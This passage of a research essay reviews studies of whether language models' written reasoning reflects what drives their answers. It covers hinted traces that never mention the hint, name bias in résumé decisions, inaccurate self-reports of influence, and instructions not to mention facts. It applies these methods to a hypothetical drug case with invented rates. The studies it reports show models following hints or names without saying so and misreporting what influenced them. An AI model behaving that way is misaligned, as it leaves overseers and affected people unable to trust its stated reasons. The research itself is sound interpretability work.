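Removing a fact before the model reasons doesn't show whether the fact affects the answer through the trace. Macar and colleagues tested this for hints by moving traces from one prompt to another, which they call transplanting. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning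 the hint.

They then cut each trace after every sentence in turn, placed the retained part after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the retained part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. Traces written with a hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

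The researchers conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, and that its influence remains in the text after the hint is removed. The traces clearly made the model more likely to give the hinted answer. The gradual rise in that likelihood is weaker evidence about the hint, because any trace that ends in a particular answer tends to make that answer more likely as it goes on. If the hinted traces raised the likelihood earlier or more steadily than traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, that would be better evidence that the hint had shaped the reasoning throughout.

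To adapt this method to the Brooks case, a researcher would have the model write one trace with the quantity in the indictment and another without it, then try each trace under both indictments. The table gives invented conviction rates when the model only has to add a verdict:

| | Trace written with the quantity | Trace written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment with the quantity | 70% | 55% |
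| Indictment without the quantity | 65% | 40% |

Including the quantity raises the rate from 40% to 70%, a total effect of 30 percentage points. Under the reduced indictment, using the trace written with the quantity raises the rate from 40% to 65%, so that trace alone can account for 25 points. The full indictment alone can account for 15 points. Together these effects add up to 40 points rather than 30 because the trace and the indictment partly substitute for each other.

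The researcher should repeat this over many pairs of traces, cutting each trace before the verdict appears. Cutting at several earlier points would show where the trace starts to carry the quantity's effect.

Transplanting a trace is also harder when the trace restates the evidence. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem because their traces never mentioned the hint, so nothing in them looked out of place without it. If a Brooks trace mentions 47 grams but the indictment gives no quantity, the model might question the number or treat it as its own invention. The researcher could edit the restatements out of the trace, but its inferences would remain, as they did in the log-file experiment.

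*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) used a similar combination of changes with robots, swapping one object or place for another in either the robot's instruction or the reasoning its control model wrote. When the instruction was wrong, supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. The written reasoning therefore influenced the robot's actions in both cases, but more when the instruction was wrong.

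### Case evidence in résumés

The résumé study by Macar and colleagues is closer to a court case. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT job. The researchers picked eight résumés that produced mixed decisions, averaging 46% in favour of an interview. They paired each résumé with four names that differed in the gender and race they suggested, and the model wrote 500 traces for each pairing, or 16,000 in total.

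The researchers resampled each trace once from every sentence and grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning. A single continuation says little about one sentence, but averaging over a cluster gives a more stable estimate. They defined the effect of a cluster C as

Effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ p(yes | trace up to and including sᵢ) − p(yes | trace up to sᵢ₋₁) ].

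For one résumé, writing "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, writing that the applicant had managed teams, projects and budgets raised it by 3.6 points. Both sentences appear to restate facts from the résumé, which is some evidence that restatements can affect a decision. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" contains no evidence, yet it had one of the largest effects, raising the chance by 7.5 points for one résumé, perhaps because it made clear that the decision was about interviewing him, not hiring him.

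An effect of only one or two points is weak evidence about how the model weighed a fact. "The candidate is John Smith" seems to contain only a placeholder name, yet its effect ranged from −2.6 to +1.5 points across résumés. The researchers say that sentences describing an applicant as overqualified encouraged rejections, but "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the five most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

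The formula also gives low scores to sentences that the model almost always writes. Suppose the model restates the 47 grams in 95% of traces. It convicts Brooks 70% of the time when it does so and 30% of the time when it writes something else. Before that sentence, the expected conviction rate is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%. The restatement therefore raises the rate by only 2 points, even though the conviction rates for the two kinds of trace differ by 40 points.

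*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a related measure called advantage, which is how much a step changes the model's expected result. It contrasts advantage with necessity, which concerns what would happen without the step. A strong model might solve a logic problem after resampling from any step, so no single step would be necessary. For the Brooks case, the researcher should report both how much a restatement changes the expected verdict and how the verdict differs without it.

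Changing the names tests information in the prompt more directly. The researchers changed only the name and let the model write new traces, so the difference in interview rates is the total effect of the name. They compared Black female with white male applicants, the pair with the largest difference. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to have effects in the direction of the known bias, but the correlation was only 0.25.

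A regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's total effect to differences in which kinds of sentence appeared, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This doesn't prove that those sentences caused the effect. The traces included sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no", which could account for much of the effect in a regression even if they only stated a decision the model had already made.

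The researchers could have used the same method to measure the total effect of removing the applicant's languages or years of experience from the résumé, but they did not. Together with the sentence effects, that measurement would show whether a fact changed the decision and which parts of the reasoning changed with it.

### Asking the model what it used

Asking a model what influenced it would take much less computation, but current models answer this poorly. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and asked them whether they had relied on the suggestion. They scored the replies by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on suggestions that had influenced it and its accuracy on suggestions that had not. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random answers would score 0.50.

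Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of those that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answers and 23% of those that had not, but its reports would still mislead a judge too often to replace a removal test.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models on statements they had corrected using removal-test results, which raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which JeaniceK and colleagues used for their masking tests, improved from 0.62 to 0.85. But Qwen3-8B, after being trained to acknowledge suggestions in its trace, scored 0.74 in the trace and only 0.50 in its final answer.

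These were short questions with suggested answers. The quantity of cocaine in an indictment doesn't specify a verdict, and several facts may support the same one. Even a well-trained model might therefore be worse at reporting which of those facts influenced it.

### Telling the model not to mention a fact

A researcher might save effort by leaving the quantity in the indictment and telling the model not to mention it. The model would restate the quantity less often, but it would still see it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested similar instructions in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They told models that already knew an answer to write reasoning that led to it, without revealing the answer until the end.

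They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. They also measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. If Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning, this second measure is

(1/|R|) Σₜ [ H(p(· | Q, R₍<t₎)) − H(p(· | Q, A, R₍<t₎)) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is certain of the next token. If the average entropy is 1.2 without the answer and 0.9 with it, the score is 0.3. The researchers call this trajectory anchoring.

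Compared with a neutral instruction, a strongly worded prohibition reduced word overlap by 3.3% but increased trajectory anchoring by 10.9%. Both percentages come from scores that the researchers rescaled for comparison. So the reasoning repeated slightly less of the answer's wording but became more dependent on the answer.

Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and keep thinking of it. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The measurements fit that explanation but don't test it directly, and the instruction may have changed the style of the reasoning in other ways. The experiment also used a known answer rather than case evidence. Still, the 47 grams could influence every sentence of a Brooks trace written under such an instruction, even if the trace never mentioned them.

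### How many traces a test needs

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. Generating 100 continuations from each of the 26 sentences in the Brooks trace would take 2,600 runs for that one trace. A researcher who only wants the total effect of the quantity can use fewer runs by removing it before the model reasons. She would need about 390 traces with the quantity and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in an evenly split verdict at the usual 5% significance level.

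She can reuse the traces from the full indictment when testing other facts, so testing ten facts separately would take 11 sets of 390, or 4,290 traces, and about 77,000 for all 18 ambiguous cases. Filtering out continuations that restate the quantity would waste more runs. If only 14% never restate it, she would need almost 2,800 runs to collect 390, and those 390 might still be unusual in other ways.
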